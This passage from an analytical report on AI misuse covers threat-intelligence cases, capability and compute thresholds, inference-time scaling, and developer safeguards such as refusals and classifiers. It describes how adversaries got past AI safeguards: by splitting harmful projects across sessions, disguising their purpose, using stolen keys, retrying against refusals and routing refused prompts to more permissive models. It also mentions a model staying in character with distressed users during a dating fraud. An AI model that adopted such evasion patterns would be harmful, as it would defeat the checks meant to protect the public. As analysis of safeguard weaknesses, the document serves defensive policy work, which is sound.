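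Google's analysts see a similar trend in their own and other companies' models. In September 2026 they warned that AI was giving attackers with few resources a reach once limited to states (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*). At that point they had seen only partly automated attempts to find and exploit flaws. Ten weeks later, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported the first fully automated system, which the analysts had found on an exposed server. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* explains that the system compared popular web software before and after each security update, worked out what the update had fixed, and attacked sites that had not yet installed it. It could use both frontier models and models running locally.

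OpenAI has said that such work doesn't require the best model. In April 2026 its head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, said that "even capable mid-tier systems can provide meaningful operational advantage", quoted in Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*. Baker was arguing that OpenAI should give defenders wider access to its stronger models, so the statement suited the company's plans. But it is in tension with a policy that reserves the strongest cyber safeguards for models rated High or above.

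### Harms that no threshold covers

Much of the misuse in the public record falls outside the three areas that OpenAI's framework tracks.

The engineers in Yemen used several copies of Claude Code as a small software team, with one writing guidance code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. They test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic's safeguards had blocked many of their requests, but the group hid the purpose of its work and split the work across many sessions. Anthropic responded by adding filters for weapons development, without waiting for a model to cross a capability threshold.

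In Mali, a consultant who probably worked with the state intelligence service used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. The consultant had the warrant requirement removed from the part that writes a dossier on any phone number. The finished system runs on local models, so Anthropic's ban on the account did not shut it down.

The dating-app studio ran more than 4,700 fake personas, which talked to at least 25,000 real people in two weeks. Any single conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and the model stayed in character even in some exchanges where users disclosed serious illness or distress. A more capable model would not have made this fraud much worse, because the fraud depended on large quantities of cheap, fluent text, which weak models can supply.

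Influence operations have had mixed results. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described an elaborate fake institute that seems to have reached few people. A fake think tank that OpenAI exposed in October was more successful. Its operators tricked people in Latin America into doing real research for it, and politicians in several countries probably commented on its material. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, OpenAI placed it in the second-highest category of a six-level impact scale, the first time it had given an operation that rating.

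### Why partial help matters

None of these adversaries needed a model that could do everything. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* explains why in terms of attacker scarcity, the assumption that few organisations will face a skilled attack because the expertise is rare. A software company with 50 employees may have poor defences and still be fairly safe, because anyone capable of such an attack has more valuable targets. If a model makes skilled attacks easier, the company loses that protection even though its own systems haven't changed.

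Suppose a hypothetical attack takes 100 hours of skilled work at $200 an hour, or $20,000, and succeeds one time in ten. The attacker breaks even only on victims who would pay at least $200,000. If a model cuts the hardest step from 60 of those hours to six, the attack costs $9,200 and the break-even payment falls to $92,000. Every organisation that would pay between $92,000 and $200,000 is then worth attacking, even though the attack is not a new kind and is no more likely to succeed.

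Irregular argues that early evaluations missed this effect because they tested whether a model could complete a whole attack alone. A model can fail that test and still do the step that used to require a specialist. In one of Irregular's own tests, for example, the model must find the flaw in an unusual digital signature scheme and forge signatures. Until recently, experts could do tasks like this but the best models could not.

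This argument rests on evaluations rather than a count of attacks, but Anthropic's investigators reached much the same conclusion from real cases. They found that AI cuts the skill and labour needed for each campaign while leaving the possible gains about the same, which makes "previously marginal targets viable". They add that people still choose the targets, review the stolen material and turn it into money. The savings may therefore shrink once those tasks become the slowest part of the work.

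OpenAI's definition of High mentions removing bottlenecks that keep attacks from scaling up, so a threshold can in principle account for the scarcity of attackers. But it is hard to decide where to put the threshold, because no single level of capability marks the start of the problem. Attack costs fall a little with each improvement, and different victims become worth attacking at different points.

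### Biology

Capability thresholds have shaped Anthropic's biology safeguards. Its tests placed Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, so it gave them less stringent safeguards. These aimed mostly to keep novices from information about known biological weapons. For today's models the evidence is no longer certain, and the company writes that "we cannot make that same assurance". As a precaution, it has given recent models, most notably Claude Fable 5, stronger restrictions that cover a wide range of dual-use questions (those that matter for both medicine and weapons).

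At this point the inability argument stops holding. Anthropic does not say that it misjudged the older models, and one of its cases gives some support to its original judgement. The scientist planning avian influenza experiments wanted to study how the virus adapts to mammals, which could help experts recognise a natural pandemic strain early or help someone create one. Filters blocked this work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the scientist used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic thinks they gave mostly clerical help, and much less than a better model would have given.

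In the same case, the threshold still left the weaker models available to the scientist, who exchanged thousands of messages with them over several weeks, from a region that Anthropic doesn't serve and under a disguised identity. Whether that is acceptable depends on the estimate that the weaker models added little, which outsiders can't check.

Another problem is that the safeguards on older models were meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons, but all five of the biology cases that Anthropic published involve working scientists, most of them with links to state-supported research. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. Two were redesigning toxins for medical purposes, but their work could also serve a weapons programme. The filters let nearly all of it through because they weren't designed to stop it. In the reseller case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to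 draft a complete grant application on how orthopoxviruses evade the immune system. It was not blocked, since the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

Anthropic concludes that filters alone can't separate good from bad uses here and that it needs to know who the user is. Each company currently decides for itself which research to allow. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, objected in Boston 25 News that this leaves companies making value judgements for all of society without democratic oversight.

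Experimental evidence on novices is thin. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues had 153 novices attempt a series of laboratory tasks, some with language models and the rest with only the internet. In the AI group 5.2% completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. With groups of about equal size, those rates correspond to four people and five, so the main comparison was unlikely to detect any effect that wasn't very large.

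An analysis the researchers added afterwards pooled the separate tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have hindered the novices or more than doubled their chances. The uncertainty grows when tasks depend on one another. If a project needed three such tasks in a row, and the effect were the same and independent in each, a factor of 1.4 would make overall success 2.7 times as likely, with a range from 0.4 to 18 times.

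The trial used mid-2025 models, about the same generation as those Anthropic considered well below its threshold. Its result is consistent with that judgement but doesn't really test it, because Hong and colleagues recruited novices and Anthropic was referring to sophisticated users. No comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared.

Partial help probably matters less in biology than in hacking for now. A hacker who fails against one company can try the next with almost no extra time or money, and software can automate the attempts. Someone working with a virus needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and loses days or weeks with each failure. If laboratory work is the hardest step, making the planning easier doesn't enable many more attackers or expose many more targets. But a single successful biological attack could do far more damage than a single data theft, so a small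 increase in its probability matters more.

### What the reports leave out

Each developer sees only its own users, and often only one stage of what they do. Anthropic notes that it can see people preparing an influence operation but not what happens after the operation goes live. Several adversaries it describes combined Claude with other companies' models or with models they ran themselves, so no single company saw the whole operation.

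The published cases are also not typical, as Anthropic states, because it chose the most notable and novel ones. That is reasonable for a warning to defenders, but it means nobody can tell from them how common misuse is or how fast it is growing. A sweep of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states gives some sense of proportion. It found about 35 research efforts in biology, most of them ordinary civilian science.

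David Stiefel of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security think tank, found it encouraging that Anthropic had detected and disrupted the attempts it described. In the think tank's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, he advises readers neither to dismiss the findings nor to overreact to them. But a company can publish only the cases it has detected, so the record would look just as reassuring if Anthropic had missed nine operations for every one it caught.

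The hardest thing to establish is what an attacker would have managed without AI. Anthropic tries to judge uplift from the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but it has no comparison group. Attackers' own records are not much help either. For example, according to CNA, the Russian operators in OpenAI's October case asked ChatGPT to find events they could take credit for even if they had played no part in them.

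### Does a new model add much risk?

Some people conclude from existing misuse that a new model adds little risk, because attackers already have capable tools. In their view, withholding the model mainly inconveniences honest users.

The threat reports contain evidence for this view. In Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, says most attackers still exploit known flaws that nobody has fixed. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* reports that OpenAI found the Russian and Iranian campaigns mostly used methods older than generative AI. When Claude refused to help with research on the chikungunya virus, the platform that had passed on the request started sending such prompts to more permissive models from other developers.

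But attackers can do more damage with an old method if they use it faster and on more victims, and Hultquist himself said that speed and scale had increased greatly. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace at which people discover and exploit flaws. NTN24 reported that disclosures and exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Attacks on flaws with no available fix rose much less, from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026, before reaching 22 in August. A single month doesn't establish a trend, and defenders also use AI to find flaws, which adds to the disclosures. Still, the figures suggest that better models are having some effect.

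Attackers' choices also suggest that they see newer models as more useful than existing ones. A Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, hoping among other things to reach an unreleased Claude model. It failed, but it is unlikely to have tried if it thought existing models were just as good. Stolen access is also attractive because the victim pays the bill and the activity appears under the victim's name. In the avian influenza case, Anthropic believes that blocking the work on newer models reduced the help considerably. Blocking it would have achieved nothing if older models had been an adequate substitute.

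The marginal-risk argument also relies on a moving baseline, which can hide how much total risk has grown. A developer can fairly say that its new model adds little risk beyond a rival's, but the rival can say the same six months later. The argument is strongest when an equally capable and accessible model already exists and no one can withdraw it, and much weaker for a model that is clearly ahead of the others.

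### Are stronger safeguards already overdue?

Others conclude from the same cases that developers should have added stronger safeguards long ago. They argue that the thresholds must be too high, because people are using models below them to steal data, build weapons and monitor whole populations.

This goes too far as a general claim, because many of the adversaries got past existing safeguards. They reached Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it, used stolen keys, or split a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces. In one Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but did less well when the user spread the work over smaller sessions. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform, the operator returned within days. A stricter filter on single requests would have done little to prevent any of this.

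The cases also don't show how much stronger safeguards would hinder legitimate use. Weighing the trade-off Anderljung and Hazell describe requires the numbers of legitimate uses and misuses, and the companies publish neither. Claude Haiku may have helped someone plan dangerous experiments, but that alone doesn't justify imposing Critical-level controls on everyone who uses Haiku.

The evidence better supports a narrower version of the claim. OpenAI's framework has no threshold for fraud, surveillance, conventional weapons or influence operations, so a safeguard that waited for one would never take effect. In hacking, models below the top level are already changing which victims are worth attacking. Monitoring an account's behaviour over time, or making stolen access harder to use, would have been relevant to most of the cases above, whatever the model's rating. For biology, the record supports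 the more limited conclusion that developers should not rely on a threshold designed around novices when the people testing its limits are trained scientists.

Stolen access also raises doubt about the ratings, because an attacker who isn't paying can let a model keep trying long after a tester with a fixed budget would have stopped and recorded a failure. NTN24 reported that Google's incident responders dealt with several cases in 2026 in which criminals broke into a company's cloud account and ran AI models at its expense, sometimes adding more than $100,000 to the bill in a day.

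## How spending more computation changes what a model can do

A model's parameters don't change after training, but whoever runs it, whether a tester or someone who stole it, decides how much computation to use on each task. Using more computation to get better results from the same model is called inference-time scaling. Researchers usually measure this computation in tokens, the short pieces of text (often a word or part of a word) that a model reads and writes.

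### Longer reasoning, more attempts, more copies

A model can use more computation by reasoning for longer. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, works through a problem in writing before it answers, so it can notice a mistake and change its approach. Agents can work for hours, running programs and reading the results. When the record of that work grows too long for the model to process, the scaffold can replace the older part with a summary.

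A user can also run the same task many times from scratch and keep whichever result works. Or a scaffold can split the task among copies of the model that pass their results to one another, as in the Yemen case and OpenAI's laboratory attacks with Astra.

It is hard to know in advance whether a model will do better with one long run or several shorter ones. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, splitting the budget raised the average success rate from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, splitting it made little difference on average, and three of the newest models did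 worse. The sample had only 12 FrontierMath problems, so chance may explain some of this. An attacker can try both approaches, so a tester who allows only one may miss what a model could achieve with the other.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p each time it starts afresh. It fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

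1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% in 100 attempts and 95% in 300. At $5 per attempt, a success costs $500 on average ($5 ÷ 0.01).

If a tester makes only ten attempts at this task, there is about a 90% chance that all of them fail. The tester might then report that the model can't do it, even though anyone willing to spend $1,500 very probably could get it done. This is a serious problem for the inability argument, because an adversary may be able to afford far more attempts than the tester made.

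But applying the formula to an average success rate can overstate an attacker's chances. Suppose a model cannot do half the tasks in a set and has a 2% chance per attempt at each of the others. Its average success rate on a single attempt is 1%, but it will never complete more than half the tasks, however many attempts it makes.

| Attempts at each task | Share solved if every task has a 1% chance | Share solved if half have a 2% chance and half have none |
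|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 300 | 95% | just under 50% |

With ten attempts the two cases look almost the same, so testing a model on a small budget can't show whether it would solve nearly everything on a larger budget or only about half. The same uncertainty applies to the hardest challenges in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which neither Astra nor Sol solved. Both models may be unable to solve them, or they may have a small chance at some of them that didn't show up in the tests.

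The formula also assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences beyond the money spent on it. That is roughly true for someone looking for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer, but much less true for someone attacking a live network, where a failure can alert the defenders and make the next attempt harder.

Tests in *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) suggest that an agent does better to continue a run, where it can learn from its mistakes, than to keep starting again, but only up to a point. The tests gave four agent systems budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and scored them with Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Making ten times as many independent attempts adds exactly 400 points, because the best of the larger batch will beat the best of the smaller batch ten times out of eleven. At small budgets, several agents gained more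 than 400 points from a tenfold increase in tokens. At the largest budgets, all of them were still improving but gained less than 400 points when the results were pooled, so a user who could pick out the best result would have done better to spend the extra tokens on fresh attempts.

### Recognising a success

One success in 100 attempts is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. McFadyen and colleagues tested how much this matters by letting models submit answers repeatedly. In some runs the models were told whether each answer was correct, and in others only that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions raised the success rate by 25 percentage points with this feedback and by 9 points without it. On a benchmark of medical conversations, models without feedback often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

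A poor check can be worse than none, because a long enough search may find answers that pass the check without solving the problem. *MLS-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can invent better machine-learning methods, reports that two methods of intensive search maintained or improved the scores available to the system, while its performance declined in settings hidden from it.

Hackers can usually check reliably whether an exploit worked, often within seconds. In biology, the check may be a laboratory experiment. If an attempt costs $5 in computation but testing it in the laboratory costs $2,000, the expected cost of a success at p = 1% rises from $500 to $200,500. Cheaper computation would hardly change that figure. A model that reasons for longer might still raise p by making fewer mistakes, but McFadyen and colleagues did not test tasks related to biological weapons, so the results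 for hacking may not carry over.

Defenders may gain less from extra computation than attackers do. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which compared security agents, success at attacking kept rising with more computation, whereas the strongest models came close to their best defensive results within about 20 tool calls. That could be only because the defensive tasks were shorter. If the pattern holds more widely, though, giving everyone more computation would help attackers more.

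### Cyber tests with larger budgets

The most detailed evidence on how token budgets affect hacking comes from tests that AISI and Irregular ran with much larger budgets than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs with the larger limit cost around $10 on average and always less than $60, which would not deter a criminal group or a state.

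AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports how spending more computation affects models' "time horizons". A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes four times out of five, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The table gives two estimates of this horizon, along with results from The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours. The figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026).

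| Measure | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon of one recent model | About 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens | About 4 hours with 50 million |
| 80% time horizon at the frontier | About 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens | About 14 hours with 50 million |
| Completing all 32 steps of The Last Ones | No model did so with less than 30 million tokens | Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million |

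The 14-hour estimate is the least certain of these. The longest task in the suite is 12 hours long, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), so the estimate probably extends beyond anything the institute tested. AISI says it still uses the small budget of 2.5 million tokens for its main trend because that limit lets it compare new models with old ones. Without a limit, the best models succeed so often that it can't calculate a time horizon.

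The Last Ones is easier than a real attack in some respects. Nobody defends the network, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks. But the model was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so its result is a lower bound on what it can do against this kind of target.

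Tests with a small token budget underestimate a model's ability more on long tasks than on short ones. In AISI's data, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that would take a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. OpenAI's cyber thresholds concern whole operations and attacks on hardened systems, which are long tasks, so a test with a tight limit would be least reliable on the work these thresholds describe.

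Newer models also make better use of a large token budget. AISI estimates that progress across models released over the past year was about 60% faster when measured with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A developer that kept testing with the smaller budget would underestimate how quickly it was approaching a threshold and have less time to prepare than it expected.

The benefit of more computation depends on the task. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget for FrontierMath from 1 million to 10 million tokens, the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points on average. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark that testers already run with large budgets, nearly doubling the limit added 0.3 points. On the medical benchmark, every model stopped improving early. On AISI's shorter hacking tasks, however, all ten models they examined were still improving at the limit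 of 50 million tokens.

### Why a threshold needs a budget

Suppose a developer promises stronger safeguards for any model that can take over a small corporate network by itself. If its testers allow 10 million tokens for The Last Ones, Mythos Preview fails. If they allow 100 million, it succeeds in three attempts out of ten. Both results are valid, so the testers can't say whether the model has crossed the threshold until someone specifies a token budget, a scaffold and a time limit.

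As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If a company had set its threshold at 20%, the model could fall above or below it depending on the token limit set in the test software.

The time limit matters separately from the budget. An attacker can pay for 1,000 short runs at once, but steps that depend on earlier results must run in order. Astra took more than a day to break out of a browser, so it would have failed a one-day test.

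### The effect on compute thresholds

Compute thresholds have a more basic problem, because they don't count what users spend after training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, raised this in February 2025. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested a rule of thumb in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

Effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

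A model trained with 10²⁴ operations is well below the EU's threshold. If a user spends 10,000 times the normal amount of computation on a task, the rule gives an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model would perform about as well as one trained with 10²⁷ operations. Ord thought this threatened to break the whole approach, although he noted that many techniques reached a point where more computation didn't help.

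He had softened this position by October 2025. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, he wrote that inference scaling would "complicate" compute thresholds but that governments need not abandon them, since the most capable models would probably still need a lot of training. He also wrote that serving millions of customers at 10,000 times the normal cost would be ruinous, but an adversary may need excellent answers to only a few questions, such as how to obtain a chemical weapon. More models would therefore be good enough for an adversary than for a business. *The Inference Gap* argues that developers could keep training compute below a regulatory threshold and rely on inference to reach frontier performance.

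Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, checked these worries against published benchmark results. The work was part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose governance team wants a treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The paper combined test scores and token counts from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, with estimates of training computation from the research group Epoch AI. Its main comparison grouped results on four benchmarks by training computation and tokens used, then averaged the ten best scores in each group.

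Scores showed diminishing returns and levelled off in every half-year period. Models with more training also scored higher at any given number of tokens. To estimate how much extra inference can make up for less training, Ruiloba Portilla looked at how many tokens models needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. By this estimate, a model with a tenth of the training needs about 25 times as much inference to do as well.

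The figure is approximate. The analysis gives token counts of 111,300 for the model with more training and 1.6 million for the one with less, a ratio of about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both ratios are consistent with an earlier estimate of one to two orders of magnitude by Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI, and that estimate was also a source for Ord's rule. The true ratio of computation may be lower than the ratio of tokens, because a model with less training is usually smaller and needs less computation for each token. The training figures for most commercial models are estimates.

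The rate also varies by task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two models that OpenAI released on the same day, one trained with about nine times as much computation as the other. The larger model gained about five times as much from longer reasoning on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on a test of customer-service agents. None of the study's four main benchmarks involves hacking, where AISI found that models kept improving at very large computing budgets.

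At an exchange rate of 14 or 25, compute thresholds keep much of their value for ordinary commercial use, because few companies would pay that much more for every query to avoid regulation. The thresholds protect less well against misuse. If a task costs $2 on the larger model, an attacker could do it on the smaller one for $28 to $50, provided the smaller model could do it at all. Ruiloba Portilla also left out repeated attempts, which an attacker with a good way to check the results would certainly use.

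Developers can also use inference in training. They can have a model reason at length, train a new model to give the same answers quickly, and repeat. A similar process made DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero far better than any human at the board game Go. Ord isn't sure it will work for language models. Ruiloba Portilla thinks that if it does, it would be a harder problem for compute thresholds than extra inference by users, because the gains would be built into the next model.

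### The effect on capability thresholds

A capability threshold can't be evaded in the same way. If a model trained with modest computation becomes dangerous when run with much more, testers who use enough computation will see it. For this reason, Ord suggests that regulators could rely more on capability tests that assume large inference budgets.

A developer has to decide before release how much computation to use in testing a model, and users can exceed that amount afterwards. They can do so without spending more money, because prices fall. Ruiloba Portilla estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on Artificial Analysis's main index falls by a factor of about 73 a year. That figure is the median of estimates that differ enormously. Excluding one outlier and weighting the rest by precision gives 27. Even at the lower rate, an attack that needs $27,000 of computation today would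 cost about $1,000 in a year. The attack could therefore become affordable to many more attackers even if the model that passed the test hasn't changed.

### Gains from systems and assets

Using more computation during inference is one of several ways to improve a finished model's performance. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes it from two others.

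Systems gains come from what people build around the model, such as tools, scaffolds and extra training for a narrow purpose. Google's Big Sleep, which connected a language model to a debugger and a source code browser, was the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software flaw. Scaffolds take skill to invent but are easy to copy. A model is a large file that its owner can try to protect from theft, but a good scaffold may be a few pages of code and instructions that anyone can post online.

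Asset gains come from resources that the developer and its testers don't have. A government could give a model secret data on enhanced pathogens, or a list of undisclosed software flaws. Goemans and colleagues admit that outsiders can't measure these gains well. Only the few actors with such assets can make these gains, but they include states with large cyber forces.

In practice, the gains from scaffolding and larger token budgets combine. An agent that finds software flaws may need a scaffold to use a debugger and a large token budget to search thousands of files.

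Goemans and colleagues discuss the objection that the base model remains the main constraint. Big Sleep and other impressive systems used models at or near the frontier, and a weak model with a clever scaffold is still a weak system. On this view, a developer or government that controlled the best models would control most of the danger, and improvements made elsewhere would have little effect on it.

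AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) gives this objection some support. The best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2, stalled around step 11 of The Last Ones even with 100 million tokens. A run with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, cost $1.19, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. An attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run, but the extra runs wouldn't help if they all got stuck at the same place. AISI can't say whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of a long plan. A better scaffold might fix the second problem.

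Goemans and colleagues reply that even if the frontier model determines the most that can be done, cheap and widely available models are improving with better scaffolds and more inference. More people can therefore achieve dangerous results, although no single result is more dangerous than before. They mention a small, 4-billion-parameter model that matched OpenAI's o3-mini on some tests by repeatedly combining its own answers. They want to keep controls on models and add others, including checks on the companies that build systems and, if privacy and cost allow, on rented computing.

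This reply mostly points to a different danger rather than refuting the objection. For the Critical cyber level, which requires attacks on many hardened systems, the quality of the base model probably matters most. But much of the misuse in the public record came from people doing known things faster and against more victims. In those cases, the number of capable attackers matters more than what the best of them could do, and the base model sets a less useful limit.

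### Testing for a particular attacker

The best fix is to change what a capability test measures. Goemans and colleagues describe developers moving from asking "what is the model capable of" to asking what an actor with given resources could get out of it in a given time. A developer might specify a criminal group with $10,000, two weeks and the best public scaffold, and separately a state agency with $10 million, a year and its own engineers. Each case includes the budget, scaffold and time limit missing from the original question, and a company could attach different safeguards to each.

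AISI normally makes five attempts at each of its shorter hacking tasks, so it would miss an ability with a 1% success rate about 95% of the time. Testers would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it. At $10 per attempt, that would cost $3,000 for one task and $213,000 for a suite of 71, which a frontier developer could easily afford for a major release. It would be harder for the developer to test every combination of scaffold and budget, or to run a test for a year to find out what a state might do in that time.

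Testers may be able to estimate what a model can do with a large budget by running it with smaller budgets. AISI is developing methods for this, and has found that success rises with the logarithm of the budget, which is a useful start. But the curves in *When Agents Slow Down* bend at the largest budgets, so extending a straight line from small tests could overstate what an attacker would achieve. The line could also understate it if a model makes little progress until the budget is large enough to complete a crucial step.

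Someone also has to decide which attackers to assume. A developer that assumes a poor, unskilled attacker will judge its models safer than one that assumes a state, and Anthropic's experience with biology safeguards designed around novices suggests that this choice is easy to get wrong. Stolen accounts make the choice harder because they can give a small gang a large company's computing budget for a few days. There may be no good way to account for restricted assets, because a company can't test its model with a foreign government's secrets.

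The result of such a test also goes out of date. The $10,000 that bought the imaginary criminals too little computation at release may buy enough a few months later, and somebody may publish a scaffold the testers never thought of. Goemans and colleagues recommend that developers watch for new techniques and test released models again. But an attacker may have been using a new technique for some time before the developer learns of it.

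## Safeguards that run on every model

A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can inspect every request and answer. The developer can apply safeguards to all its hosted models without first knowing what each one can do. Those safeguards are then already in place if someone finds a scaffold that makes a model more capable after release. The main ones are refusals learned in training, classifiers that check text entering and leaving the model, review of account activity over time, account suspension, and warnings shared between companies.

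Developers came to depend on these safeguards recently. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) notes that until about May 2025, the companies relied on the argument that their models lacked dangerous abilities. By August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their most powerful models might have dangerous abilities in biology, and that safeguards dealt with the risk. Much of the evidence on how well safeguards work therefore concerns the strongest models, although developers can also use refusals and classifiers on weaker ones.

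### Refusals

A developer can train a model to recognise harmful requests and either decline them or give only the safe part of an answer. The model does this using only the conversation, so refusals need no extra program and add almost nothing to running costs. But the model can't check who is asking, and people keep finding wordings that it doesn't recognise as harmful.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't measure how the models respond to ordinary harmful requests. The comparison probably also overstates Astra's improvement. OpenAI says it generated its fixed set of jailbreak prompts to beat earlier models, so if both figures come from that set, Sol was at a disadvantage. But half of those prompts came from an attacking system that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which is some evidence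 that the improvement extends to unfamiliar attacks.

A 91.5% refusal rate offers less protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of at least one success. OpenAI tests for this by giving an attacking system a fixed number of attempts and counting the model as robust only if it withstands all of them. Astra did better than earlier models, but persistent attacks remain a problem across the industry. Gray Swan, an AI security company, found that models' safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

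A refusal rate also means little without a count of false refusals, because a model that refused everything would score 100%. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of more than 1,010 prompts about weapons, terrorism and crime, therefore pairs every harmful prompt with a similar harmless one. OpenAI also reports both kinds of error for biology. The table compares OpenAI's tests of the model's refusals with tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks.

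| Biology test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: severe requests handled safely | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| OpenAI: dual-use requests handled safely | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| OpenAI: harmless requests not refused | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| SecureBio: harmful requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| SecureBio: harmless requests allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

SecureBio used different requests and its own scoring method, so its figures aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's. Still, its results show much more room for improvement than OpenAI's do. They also show a larger increase in refusals of harmless requests, from 1% to 4.7%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is better than Sol both at handling unsafe requests and at avoiding unnecessary refusals. That may be true across all subjects, but in biology OpenAI's own figures show a trade-off between the two.

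### Classifiers

A classifier is a separate program that sorts text into categories. OpenAI checks conversations in two steps. First, a fast classifier checks whether the content concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model, trained to reason about OpenAI's rules, classifies the kind of help the answer would give and blocks the answer if the risk is high. The slower model also blocks some dual-use help that the main model would provide, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus.

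Checking in two steps makes it practical to screen every conversation. As an invented example, suppose the fast check uses 0.5% as much computation as the answer itself, the slow check uses 20%, and the fast check sends 2% of conversations to the slow one. Together they add 0.5% + (2% × 20%) = 0.9% to the computation, whereas running the slow check on every conversation would add 20%. However, harmful conversations that the fast check misses never reach the slow one.

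For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also has classifiers that read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user until another check is complete. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) says that such classifiers can be harder to get round than filters that read only text, because they use the model's internal representation of what it is writing. But activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune these classifiers again for each one, which makes them less convenient as a baseline for a company with a dozen models.

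Classifiers fail when harmful text looks harmless, or when each message is acceptable but the conversation as a whole is dangerous. Timm and colleagues therefore recommend that filters use the conversation's history and that developers never rely on them alone. Four outside companies tested Astra with all its safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches, with access to the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard rules, did find new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits, and the company then added protections against them.

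### Review of accounts

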